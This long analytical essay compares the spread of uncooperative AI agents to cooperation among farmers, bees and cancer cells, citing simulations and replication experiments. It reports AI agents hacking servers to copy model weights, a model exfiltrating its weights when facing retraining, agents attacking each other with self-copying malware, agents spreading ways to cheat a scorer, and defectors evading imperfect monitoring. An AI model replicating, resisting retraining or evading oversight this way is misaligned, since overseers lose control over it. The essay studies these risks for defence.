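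Humans get nothing from pragmatic enforcers until the enforcers make up 85% of the population. Below 50%, a pragmatic enforcer acts exactly like a selfish farmer, so an operator could not tell from its behavior whether it would ever share again. If the agents wrongly believed that most others had defected, they might all stop sharing at once.

### Farms run by language models

Chassang also simulated the game with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each agent had a constitution, a short list of written principles that served as its only memory. The simulation had 100 farms and 100 rounds, with ten runs for each of four starting constitutions.

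The altruist constitution required agents to return at least 50% of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcer constitution added a rule to refuse partners that did not commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers also had to refuse partners that were not selective about their own partners. Pragmatic enforcers returned at least 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. They relaxed their trading rules if farms had returned less than 40% on average in the previous round.

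Agents learned what their partner's constitution required before deciding whether to trade. In each round, 40 farms died, and the new ones inherited the constitutions of the farms that won them. Every agent also revised its constitution each round. For a quarter of the agents, the model first rewrote one principle from scratch, using only what had happened to that agent's farm in the latest round.

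| Starting constitution | Alignment (share of beer that went to humans) | Units of beer to humans | Units of beer produced | Meetings that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The ranking fits the theory, but alignment declined over time under all four constitutions. It averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds under the first three. Pragmatic enforcement kept it higher throughout.

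Norm enforcers produced 23% less beer than altruists because they refused trades. As a result, although they gave humans a larger share than simple enforcers did, the amount was practically the same. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but gave humans 25% more beer.

Ten runs per constitution with a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking. Chassang also ran GPT-5 mini once under each of two methods of rewriting principles. Pragmatic enforcers came first both times, but norm enforcers fell behind simple enforcers in one run.

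Sharing declined gradually as agents' rules for it grew weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. By the end, agents shared very little, but many still refused trades, giving up the benefits of trading to protect sharing that had mostly stopped.

Much of the decline may come from the random rewriting of principles rather than from competition. A constitution has room for ten principles, so the rewriting replaces any given one with a probability of 2.5% per round. After 100 rounds, only about 8% of family lines would still have their original sharing rule, even if sharing put farms at no disadvantage. If farms returned half their beer until they lost the rule and nothing afterwards, alignment would average about 18%. The altruists did worse than this and all three kinds of enforcer did better, as one would expect if selection worked against sharing and enforcement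 reduced that effect. The comparison is rough, because agents can also share without a rule or lose one during an ordinary revision. Chassang chose high death and mutation rates to speed up evolution and save money. Alignment might last much longer among agents that rewrote their principles less often.

The simulations also kept the number of farms at 100. Farms that started as pragmatic enforcers invested 40% less in expansion than those that started as altruists. This did not harm the group because no outside group was competing for its land. A group of AI agents that shared generously and policed its own members well could still fall behind a less generous group.

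### Visible rules, necessary partners and inherited principles

Chassang considers the visibility of constitutions the most important of the model's strong assumptions. A company can publish the principles its agents are supposed to follow, but outsiders would find it hard to check that an agent applies them in every decision. Anarchistic honeybees escape policing because their eggs pass for the queen's, and a selfish agent could similarly display a constitution it ignores.

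In the farming game, norm enforcers can keep out a few selfish farmers even if those farmers sometimes pass for enforcers. Suppose a selfish farmer does so in a fraction m of its meetings with enforcers. While selfish farmers are rare, each invests about m and each enforcer 1 − s, so selfish farmers can spread from a tiny share of the population if m is greater than 1 − s. With s at 0.5, they have to fool the enforcers more than half the time. If they fool them a quarter of the time, the enforcers can still repel a small invasion, but the threshold for a successful invasion falls from 33% to 22%.

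Agents can also exploit a loose rule openly. Enforcers in the simulation initially returned 50% of their beer but accepted partners that committed to returning 40%. A farm that cut its return to 40% could invest 60% of its beer instead of 50%, and nobody would have a reason to refuse it under the 40% rule.

Shunning also works only if farmers need partners. If a selfish farmer could make more than half of its usual beer alone, it could invade a population of norm enforcers that gave away half of theirs. Chassang accepts that agents cannot discipline one another by shunning if production becomes heavily concentrated. They might still be able to if a few companies supplied most of the models, because many separate agents could still depend on one another.

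In the game, principles spread only when a farm wins another farm. Chassang acknowledges that agents in July 2026 spread ideas instead and, as far as the reports show, did not make full copies of themselves. The agent that started the message board passed on its research into cheating along with a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked, and later agents accepted that belief. Chassang compares this to bacteria, which can pass antibiotic resistance genes to neighbours of another species.

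If defection spreads by persuasion, the defector advantage depends on how convincing defectors are as well as how fast they grow. A cooperator could then become a defector without any farm changing owners. Refusing to trade with defectors would do little to prevent this unless cooperators also stopped reading the defectors' messages.

### When people control the electricity

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, keep people in charge and reach a bleaker conclusion. In their model, firms use machines whose software divides output between new machines and goods for people. People cannot change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets, at a price set by the market. The most useful machine builds one replacement copy of itself and uses the rest of its output for goods. Every machine installs its own software in the machines it builds,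 occasionally with a small error.

If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, an efficient economy can be stable. Machines that would make too many copies of themselves sell for nothing, so firms have no reason to give them the electricity to copy themselves, and they don't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart, one that makes slightly too many copies gets as much electricity as the others, and its descendants take over. The only stable outcome is then one where machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

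Ely and Szentes prove that the same disaster is the only stable outcome when buyers can measure, with slight error, how many copies a machine has made. Suppose measurements are off by at most 10%, and errors become steadily less likely up to that limit. Buyers scrap all the copies made by any machine whose reading is higher than an honest machine could produce. They catch a machine that makes 5% too many copies 12.5% of the time, and its line shrinks. They catch one that makes 1% too many only 0.5% of the time, and its line grows by about 0.5% per generation. The advantage rises in proportion to the excess, but the chance of detection rises with the square of the excess, so a machine's line always grows if its excess is small enough.

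This result depends on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with a 1% excess in 5% of cases, and its line would shrink.

The defector's advantage also depends on buyers never scrapping the copies of an honest machine. If buyers scrapped copies whenever a reading was more than 5% too high, they would lose 12.5% of the honest machines' copies and 18% of those from the machine with a 1% excess, which is enough to make that machine's line decline relative to the others. No single buyer has a reason to be so strict while nearly all machines are honest, but a regulator could require it.

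Ely and Szentes describe the slow build-up of selfishness that Boudry and Friederich saw no compelling reason to expect. Each step is too small for people to detect reliably, even though they control the power supply throughout. Boudry and Friederich could answer that a breeder would not let machines install their own software in their successors, and that developers can test much more than a machine's output. This answer is good as long as people choose which models to train and copy, but weaker if they leave more of that work to AI systems.

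## How bodies suppress fast-growing tumour cells

Body cells copy themselves with occasional errors, like the machines in Ely and Szentes's model, but nobody chooses which cells divide. Even so, most people go decades without a dangerous tumour.

### Why nearly identical cells defect

All the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, so they are far more closely related to each other than worker bees are. A liver cell has no descendants outside the body, but the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would therefore almost never favour a cell that competed with the others.

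Normal cells in the human oesophagus gain about 40 mutations a year on average, according to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. Most do not change how a cell behaves. But if a mutation makes a cell divide more often or survive longer, the cell's descendants inherit it and become more common in the tissue. Selection between cells therefore favours lines that exceed the body's limits on growth. Selection between animals acts against these lines, because animals that die young of cancer leave fewer offspring.

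Selection between cells is much faster than selection between bodies. A cell line that divides once a week goes through about 1,500 generations in 30 years, while people go through roughly one. A tumour can adapt to its host, but the host relies mostly on defences its ancestors evolved. The immune system is a partial exception, since it can learn to recognise new targets during an animal's life.

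A tumour's success is usually temporary. *Dogs, devils, clams and catfish* (Rogers, 2026) quotes the evolutionary ecologist Joel Brown as saying that cancers trapped in one body "die with their planet", meaning their host. But a cell line that will eventually kill its host can still outgrow its neighbours, because selection does not act on future effects.

### Six layers of defence

Only some of the body's defences count as policing. The table's last column shows which term in the illustrative model each defence changes, where μ is leakage, a is the defectors' growth advantage and e is the strength of policing.

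| Layer | How it works | Effect on defection | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | Enzymes correct damage before the cell copies it | Prevents it | Lower μ |
| Self-destruction | A damaged cell kills itself before it can multiply | Prevents it | Lower μ |
| Limits on division | A cell line stops after a certain number of divisions | Slows it | Lower a |
| Tissue structure | Tissue confines dividing cells and sheds many of their descendants | Slows it | Lower a |
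| Competition from neighbours | Fitter cells take over the tumour's space | Polices it in effect, without singling out tumours | Higher e |
| Immune attack | Immune cells kill cells that they recognise as abnormal | Polices it | Higher e |

A cell with damaged DNA can stop dividing while it repairs the damage, or it can self-destruct. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes these as the two main responses in mammals. A gene called TP53 helps trigger both, so a mutation that disables it weakens both defences. Suppose that repair, self-destruction and immune attack each miss one dangerous cell in a hundred. If they fail independently, one in a million gets past all three. But among cells with a mutation that disables the first two, one in a hundred gets through.

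Telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, help limit cell division because they get shorter each time a cell divides. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild them, but rodent species that weigh more than 10 kilograms suppress it in their body cells, according to *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025). Naked mole rats are much smaller, but their cells are unusually quick to stop dividing when they touch neighbouring cells. By 2015, researchers had examined more than 380 dead naked mole rats from laboratory colonies without finding a malignant tumour, according to Aktipis and colleagues. Some had precancerous growths, so their defences keep abnormal cells in check without preventing all of them.

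Tissue structure helps suppress fast-growing cells in the lining of the mouse oesophagus. Only the cells in the bottom layer divide. On average, half of their daughter cells stay there, while the rest move upward and eventually fall off. A mutant line can expand only if more than half of its daughter cells stay in the bottom layer, and even then it has to push into space that other cells occupy.

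### The race between growth and removal

Suppose each cell in a mutant line divides at rate b and the body removes it at a lower rate d. The line grows on average, but it may still die out by chance while it is small.

Let q be the probability that a line starting from one cell dies out. The first thing to happen to that cell is removal, with probability d/(b + d), or division, with probability b/(b + d). After a division there are two cells, and both of their lines must die out, which happens with probability q². This gives

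q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When removal is slower than growth, the second is the right one. If n cells start independent lines, the probability that all of them die out is

(d/b)ⁿ

| Cells at the start | All lines die out if d/b = 0.8 | All lines die out if d/b = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% |
| 100 | Practically never | 0.6% |

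When d/b is 0.8, the body eliminates four out of five new lines, even though it removes cells more slowly than they divide. The formula L/(r − g) does not capture this because it uses average numbers and leaves out chance. Once a line has twenty cells, the same defences almost always fail. If cells divide once a day on average, lines that survive for eight days have about twenty cells. To be sure of eliminating them after that, the body would have to remove cells faster than they divide.

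The chance that every mutant line dies out falls as new mutants keep appearing. If twenty arise one at a time over many years, it is again only 1%. Defences that, on average, remove mutant cells more slowly than the cells divide therefore also need very low leakage.

Limits on division work much better when the body also removes cells. A line that can divide 50 times could in principle produce about a quadrillion cells from one. But if d/b is 0.8, each cell has five chances in nine of dividing before the body removes it, so each generation is on average only 10/9 times as large as the last. After 50 generations, the line has grown on average only about 200-fold. A cap on how often an AI agent and its copies can reproduce might do little to contain defectors by itself, but help a lot in a group that also removes them.

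### Neighbours that push tumours out

The calculation treats each cell's fate as independent of its neighbours, which is often wrong in real tissue. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, gave mice drinking water with a mutagen found in tobacco smoke for eight weeks. The mutagen turned the lining of the oesophagus into a patchwork of clones, which are groups of cells descended from one mutant. It also produced microscopic tumours, some with only about 20 cells. Ten days after treatment, the researchers counted 588 tumours in four mice, or 147 per mouse. In six mice examined after 18 months, they counted 42, or seven per mouse.

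A 95% drop is hard to explain if cells were removed independently of one another. If cells were removed 80% as fast as they divided (d/b = 0.8), only 1% of 20-cell tumours would vanish. For 95% to vanish, removal would have to be at least 99.7% as fast as division. Yet the tumour cells divided normally, and the researchers found no dying cells in the 23 tumours they checked. Mice without a working immune system also lost their early tumours at the same rate as other mice. Colom and colleagues' images suggest that neighbouring clones squeezed whole tumours out of the tissue as they spread.

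Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers switched on a mutation that made some of the surrounding cells highly competitive, tumours disappeared faster, in close proportion to the area those cells covered. When they used a drug to remove the mutant clones' advantage, fewer tumours disappeared. Because both experiments altered the surrounding cells directly, they provide much stronger evidence than a count of tumours at different ages.

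The cells that removed the tumours were mutants themselves, like the tree wasp workers that lay eggs and also eat other workers' eggs. Many clones in the oesophagus have lost the gene Notch1, and this loss helps them displace normal cells. Once they have filled an area, they go back to behaving almost normally, according to *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*. In humans, clones with such an advantage cover less than 10% of the oesophagus when a person is in their twenties but up to 80% after the age of 60, and the tissue still works.

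Such clones can also hold back more dangerous mutants. *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* reports that cells with a mutation in the mouse version of TP53 took over most of the oesophagus within a year when their neighbours were normal, but covered only 5.5% of it in mice treated with the mutagen. Colom and colleagues do not know whether competition also removes tumours in people, though they found similar small growths in healthy human tissue.

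Some tumours survive because they are as competitive as the cells around them. More than 98% of those that remained after a year had mutations in the gene Notch1, the gene Atp2a2, or both. Healthy cells can also help a tumour. Skrupskelyte, Rojo Arias and colleagues (2026) found in *Precancerous niche remodelling dictates nascent tumour persistence* that stressed tumour cells attract fibroblasts, which normally help to heal wounds. The fibroblasts build a scaffold beneath the tumour that makes it grow faster. When the researchers placed untreated healthy cells on such a scaffold, the cells began to grow like tumour cells. Mice that received a drug to block the scaffold's assembly had fewer tumours.

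About a third of new tumours had a scaffold, compared with 82% of those that remained after eight months. Skrupskelyte and colleagues report that the number of tumours with a scaffold stayed constant, so roughly nine in ten of those without one must have disappeared. By these figures, about 60% of all the tumours disappeared, well below the 95% in the earlier counts, so the share that competition removes is still uncertain.

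Fibroblasts around a tumour respond to it as they would to a wound. Cooperative AI agents could similarly help a defector if its requests looked like ordinary work.

### What happens when doctors weaken the immune system

Kidney transplant recipients take drugs that weaken their immune system so that it doesn't attack the new organ. If immune attack were the main defence against tumours, these patients should get far more cancer of almost every kind.

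Transplant patients do get more cancer, but the increase varies greatly by age and type of cancer. *Increased cancer risk in kidney transplant patients in Scotland* followed 4,033 adults who received a first kidney between 1997 and 2021. Of these, 770 developed cancer, about four times the 194 expected from general population rates. The risk was seven times the normal rate in patients under 40 and three times in those over 60. Skin cancers other than melanoma, lymphoma and kidney cancer increased most. The study found no consistent difference for bowel, lung, breast or prostate cancer, the most common cancers in the general population.

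Wang, Lan and colleagues (2017), in *Cancer risks in recipients of renal transplants*, combined 11 studies with 79,988 patients and found a smaller overall increase, but a clearer one for some common cancers:

| Cancer | Rate relative to the general population |
|---|---|
| All cancers | 2.9 times |
| Kidney | 10.8 times |
| Thyroid | 5.0 times |
| Bladder | 3.5 times |
| Liver | 2.5 times |
| Stomach | 1.9 times |
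| Colon | 1.9 times |
| Lung | 1.7 times |
| Pancreas | 1.5 times |

Weaker policing of tumour cells is only one possible reason for these increases. Viruses cause Kaposi sarcoma and many of the lymphomas that follow transplants, so the immune system may normally prevent these cancers by controlling the viruses. Long-term kidney disease raises the risk of kidney cancer, and transplant patients see doctors often, so doctors are more likely to find their tumours. The drugs only weaken the immune system, though, so the figures could understate how much cancer a healthy one prevents.

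In *Incidence and risk of cancer emergence among patients post-kidney transplantation in Japan*, a study of 4,484 patients, the cancer rate was 2.3 times normal in the first year after the transplant, 2.9 times in the second and 1.5 times in the seventh. This does not look like a steady build-up of defectors. Doctors may have reduced the doses of immunosuppressive drugs, or early check-ups may have found tumours that were already there.

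A threefold increase is serious for patients, but it suggests the other layers stop most potential cancers. The mouse experiments fit this view, since early tumours vanished at the same rate with or without an immune system.

### Peto's paradox

If every cell has the same chance p of becoming cancerous, an animal with C cells gets cancer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᶜ

*Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) uses this formula with p set to one in a million. An animal with 10,000 cells then has a 1% risk, and one with three million cells has a 95% risk. By the same arithmetic, if each AI agent has one chance in 10,000 of becoming a defector in a given month, a group of 100 has a 1% chance of producing at least one defector that month, and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

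In 1977, the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but do not get vastly more cancer. This puzzle, known as Peto's paradox, concerns differences between species. Within a species, size does matter, and taller people get more cancer than shorter ones (Lynch, 2025, *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*).

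Recent studies disagree about Peto's paradox, the observation that larger species do not get more cancer. Compton, Harris and colleagues analysed 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species in a preprint that led to a 2024 journal article. They found that the share of animals with any tumour, benign or malignant, rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body weight, and that species with longer pregnancies had fewer tumours. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species with a different statistical method. They found more malignant tumours in larger species and concluded that the paradox was false.

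Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto had claimed only that the increase was far smaller than the number of cells would predict, not that there was none. Simons makes the same objection and estimates that cancer in Butler and colleagues' data rises from about 2.5% to 7% as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold.

If a small animal has a 2.5% risk of cancer, the formula gives a risk of a little over 7% for an animal with three times as many cells, and near certainty for one with 3,000 times as many. If the large animals' actual risk is 7%, each of their cells must be about 1,000 times less likely to cause cancer than a small animal's. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a single event makes a cell cancerous and ignores lifespan, but it shows why a small increase in risk does not remove the puzzle.

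Butler and colleagues also think that large animals evolved better defences, and they found less cancer in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly. They estimate that this history cut the Asian elephant's cancer rate by 56%, to about what they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size. Compton and colleagues object that the measure of size change treats growing and shrinking alike. A lineage that shrank quickly could have kept the strong defences of its larger ancestors, a possibility that *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* explores for birds.

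The data are too sparse to settle the details. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but were less likely to die of them, with wide uncertainty around both results. Many species have only a few dozen post-mortem records. If the true cancer rate is 10%, there is a 12% chance that no animal in a sample of 20 has cancer. The animals also lived in zoos, where their diets and lifespans may differ from those in the wild.

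### How large animals keep their risk down

Elephants have 19 extra copies of TP53, according to *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans*, and their TP53 signalling is unusually active. Damaged elephant cells may therefore self-destruct more readily. The extra copies could also serve as backups if one copy mutates.

It is less clear how much of the elephant's low risk this explains. Compton, Harris and colleagues exposed cells from 15 species to radiation to test whether species whose cells responded more strongly to DNA damage had fewer tumours. The trend was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. Elephants often develop tumours. Compton, Vincze and colleagues cite studies that found tumours in about 41% of Asian elephants, but malignant ones in only 0.4% in one study and 14.6% in another. If these figures are roughly right,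 elephants are better at keeping tumours harmless than at preventing them, though the two malignancy estimates differ greatly.

Other species rely more on prevention. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) attributes much of their resistance to cancer to unusually good DNA repair. More generally, long-lived mammals gain far fewer mutations per year than short-lived ones. A study of 16 species, summarised in *From mice to humans*, found that their cells have similar numbers of mutations at the end of life. According to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, the totals vary only about threefold, while body mass varies 40,000-fold.

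Slower mutation can therefore help explain why long-lived animals don't get much more cancer, but it doesn't explain why large animals don't. If a large animal has 1,000 times as many cells as a small one, and each cell ends life with the same number of mutations, the large animal still has 1,000 times as many chances to develop cancer. Either the later layers must prevent most of the extra cancers, or the large animal's cells must need more mutations to become cancerous.

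People bred large dogs from smaller ones very quickly, and cancer deaths rise with the weight of the breed. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* examines whether this is because large breeds have not had time to evolve better protection. An operator that expands from a hundred AI agents to ten thousand in a month faces a similar problem, because safeguards that worked for a hundred may let through too many defectors.

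### How tumours escape the immune system

Most cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, using molecules called the major histocompatibility complex (MHC). Some immune cells check these fragments and kill cells that display unfamiliar ones. Rogers explains that a tumour is hard to recognise because its cells still resemble the healthy ones they came from. If its cells also make fewer MHC molecules, immune cells have fewer fragments to check.

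Immune attack favours cells that can avoid it. Suppose immune cells recognise a tumour and remove its cells 1.2 times as fast as they divide. The tumour shrinks, but each cell's line goes through an average of five more divisions before it dies out. Suppose also that one division in a million produces a cell that immune cells cannot recognise, and that the body removes such cells only half as fast as they divide. By the formula for the race, half of these cells start a lasting line. A tumour of 1,000 cells then has a 0.25% chance of escaping, while a tumour of a million cells has a 92% chance. The immune system is equally strong in both cases, but the larger tumour goes through many more divisions that could produce a cell able to evade it.

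Timing therefore matters, and immune cells seem to respond late. In the mouse oesophagus, they were no more common in new tumours than in the surrounding tissue. They became more common as tumours grew, but Skrupskelyte and colleagues found signs that the tumours' surroundings were by then beginning to suppress the immune response. Inflammation, which is part of that response, can even help a tumour grow.

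Tumours can also escape cell competition. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* cites the argument that many tumours have mutations whose main effect is to mask weaknesses that would otherwise make them lose to neighbouring cells. In fruit flies, high insulin levels can turn one type of mutant cell from a loser into a winner, and a diabetes drug that counteracts this change suppresses the tumours. So the same cell can be easy or hard to contain, depending on its surroundings.

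### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers have spread beyond the animal in which they began. Tasmanian devils pass facial tumours to one another by biting, and the tumour cells in the bitten animal descend from the original tumour rather than from that animal's own cells. Biologists have also found contagious cancers in dogs, clams and, most recently, catfish.

A new host should be able to reject these cells, just as a patient's immune system would reject a donated kidney unless drugs suppressed it. But the dog and devil cancers can reduce their MHC molecules, which makes them harder to recognise as foreign. One clam cancer turns down many genes involved in immune signalling. Mason, in *Some animals catch cancer from others in their species*, attributes people's protection to strong immune defences, genetic diversity and the fragility of cancer cells outside the body. Diversity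 helps because a tumour that goes unnoticed in one person will probably look foreign in another. AI agents that all run on one model lack this protection, since a method that deceives one will probably deceive the rest.

Contagious cancers can become extremely common. Aktipis and colleagues report that a blood cancer of soft-shell clams affects up to 95% of animals in some populations in autumn and around 10% during the rest of the year. Researchers have since found that this cancer is contagious.

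An ordinary tumour has to evolve its ways of escaping the body's defences from scratch, and they disappear when its host dies, but a contagious tumour carries them into each new host. The new host's DNA repair cannot prevent the tumour, because the mutations happened in another animal, and the host's TP53 genes cannot make the foreign cells self-destruct. An AI agent that copied itself from one company's system into another's would get past prevention in the same way. The second company would have to detect and remove that agent, however well it had trained its own.

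## How fast uncooperative AI can spread

How long a company has to remove an invading agent depends on how the agent spreads. Uncooperative behaviour can spread among AI agents in at least three ways. An agent can start copies of itself on machines it has rented or broken into. A model that helps build its successor can pass on its tendencies through code or training data. Goals and techniques can also pass between agents as text, causing agents that are already running to defect.

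### What each day of delay costs

If the number of copies doubles every six hours, one defector becomes 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days. Each further day multiplies the number of copies to remove by 16.

| Doubling time | Copies after 1 day | After 3 days | After 10 days | Average survival below which numbers fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 16 | 4,096 | Over a trillion, in theory | 8.7 hours |
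| 1 day | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1.4 days |
| 3 days | 1.3 | 2 | 10 | 4.3 days |

The last column follows from the balance between growth and removal, as in tumours. If copies would double in time T without removal, their number falls only when the average copy survives for less than about 1.44T.

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to an industry figure cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). By then, a defector whose copies doubled every six hours would have run out of machines, while one whose copies doubled every three days would have about ten copies.

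### Agents that copy themselves

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute broke self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of its owner's systems, running the model on new machines, and persisting there. Its test, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families. Five leading models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The Institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

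Success on separate tasks is weak evidence of success on the whole sequence. An agent that completes each of four steps 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time, if the steps are independent. Air and colleagues report that, in the Institute's later results, success on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested the whole sequence by telling each agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it along with the software the model needs to act, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

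| Model | Runs refused | Success when the agent did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 27% |

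Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead. Their copying rates suggest what models with downloadable weights may be able to do once they become as capable as Claude and GPT.

Copies can make further copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to others in Finland and India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. In a separate series of tests with the larger Qwen model, only 6% of attempts at the third copy succeeded, not counting refusals.

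If each attempt takes an hour and every copy keeps trying, the population doubles in about 12 hours at a 6% success rate and in under two and a half hours at 33%. The six-hour example falls within this range, but only if the agents never run out of targets as easy as those in the tests.

Real targets would be much harder. Each test server had one simple flaw, no other defences, and the powerful processors that the models need, which few servers on the internet have. The agents also knew each server's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable.

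Model size is another limit. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect transfers of that size to look suspicious on a monitored network. One of them thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate for now because it needs so much computing power. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, so a defector might go unnoticed in the places that have the right processors.

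A defector could also rent its machines. The smaller Qwen model runs on one processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour, so running 4,096 copies would cost about $100,000 to $200,000 a day. Agents would have to earn or steal that much to keep doubling for three days, and twice as much six hours later.

These experiments measured what agents can do when told to replicate. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, according to Air and colleagues. But particular situations can provoke related behaviour. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes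 three copies of one Claude model that attacked each other with self-copying programs when their tasks conflicted, though the programs did not carry the model's weights.

### Small models on cheap devices

Replicating agents may not need powerful processors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with models small enough to run on household electronics. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 linked television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. A model in a data centre can write that many in minutes.

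Ordinary malware fails on a device its author did not plan for, but an AI agent can work out how to use it. A nine-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, spread a small model across an isolated network of eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*.

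The researchers treat the result as an upper bound because they had left those devices unprotected. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet seen a full rogue replicator. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect models of this size to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

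They also expect replication on such devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days, defenders could reverse the growth by finding copies within 4.3 days on average. A company that monitors its servers might manage this, but few people inspect their television boxes. One conventional network of hijacked devices reached more than two million machines, mostly cheap boxes and routers. If each copy ran on a group of 15 devices, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies, but together they would write only about as much text as a few dozen data-centre processors.

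Nobody could switch off such a population from one central point. Anthropic recommends making devices harder to infect but also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). In other words, people may have to contain them without ever eliminating them.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed disagree. Their review covers only systems available by mid-2025, so newer tests have largely superseded that rating. But they also found that none of their 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory, and this criticism also applies to the newer tests. Researchers can't responsibly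 release a self-replicating AI on the internet to measure how fast it spreads, so estimates of its speed will probably remain rough.

### Models that shape their successors

A model that helps build the next one can pass on its tendencies, which spreads them more slowly but can reach far more agents at once. EleutherAI, an AI research group, puts the interval between a developer's major releases at about six months. If an operator then moved 10,000 agents to the new model, they would all change together. In the farming game, such simultaneous change was one of the main dangers to norm enforcers.

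Tom's Hardware, summarising Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into production. This gives models many opportunities to influence their successors, but most of the code probably has little effect on a successor's character, and the figure doesn't measure how often models pass on a trait.

Uncooperative behavior can spread more directly through training data. EleutherAI points to research on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's text picks up that model's traits, even if the text never mentions them. A developer could therefore pass on an uncooperative tendency even after removing every openly uncooperative passage from its data.

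A trait keeps spreading only if it causes each generation of models to pass it on. EleutherAI imagines an attacker who spends $1,000 corrupting a dataset and gains control of 0.01% of a model's responses. If those responses don't corrupt the next dataset, the attack fades after one generation. EleutherAI's estimate of how well uncooperative traits reproduce rests mostly on general arguments, and it considers measuring this a high priority.

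### Instructions that pass between agents

Text is much easier to spread than a model. A thousand-word message takes up about six kilobytes, roughly a twenty-millionth of the size of the larger Qwen model. The agent that reads it already has weights and a processor. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of an instruction that copied itself from one AI application to another. Ideas also spread as text on the message board of July 2026.

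Notes can also help agents copy models faster. 华尔街见闻 reports that in Zhou and Freeman's experiments, agents that received debugging notes from the previous generation set up a model successfully in up to 84% of attempts, compared with 45% without notes.

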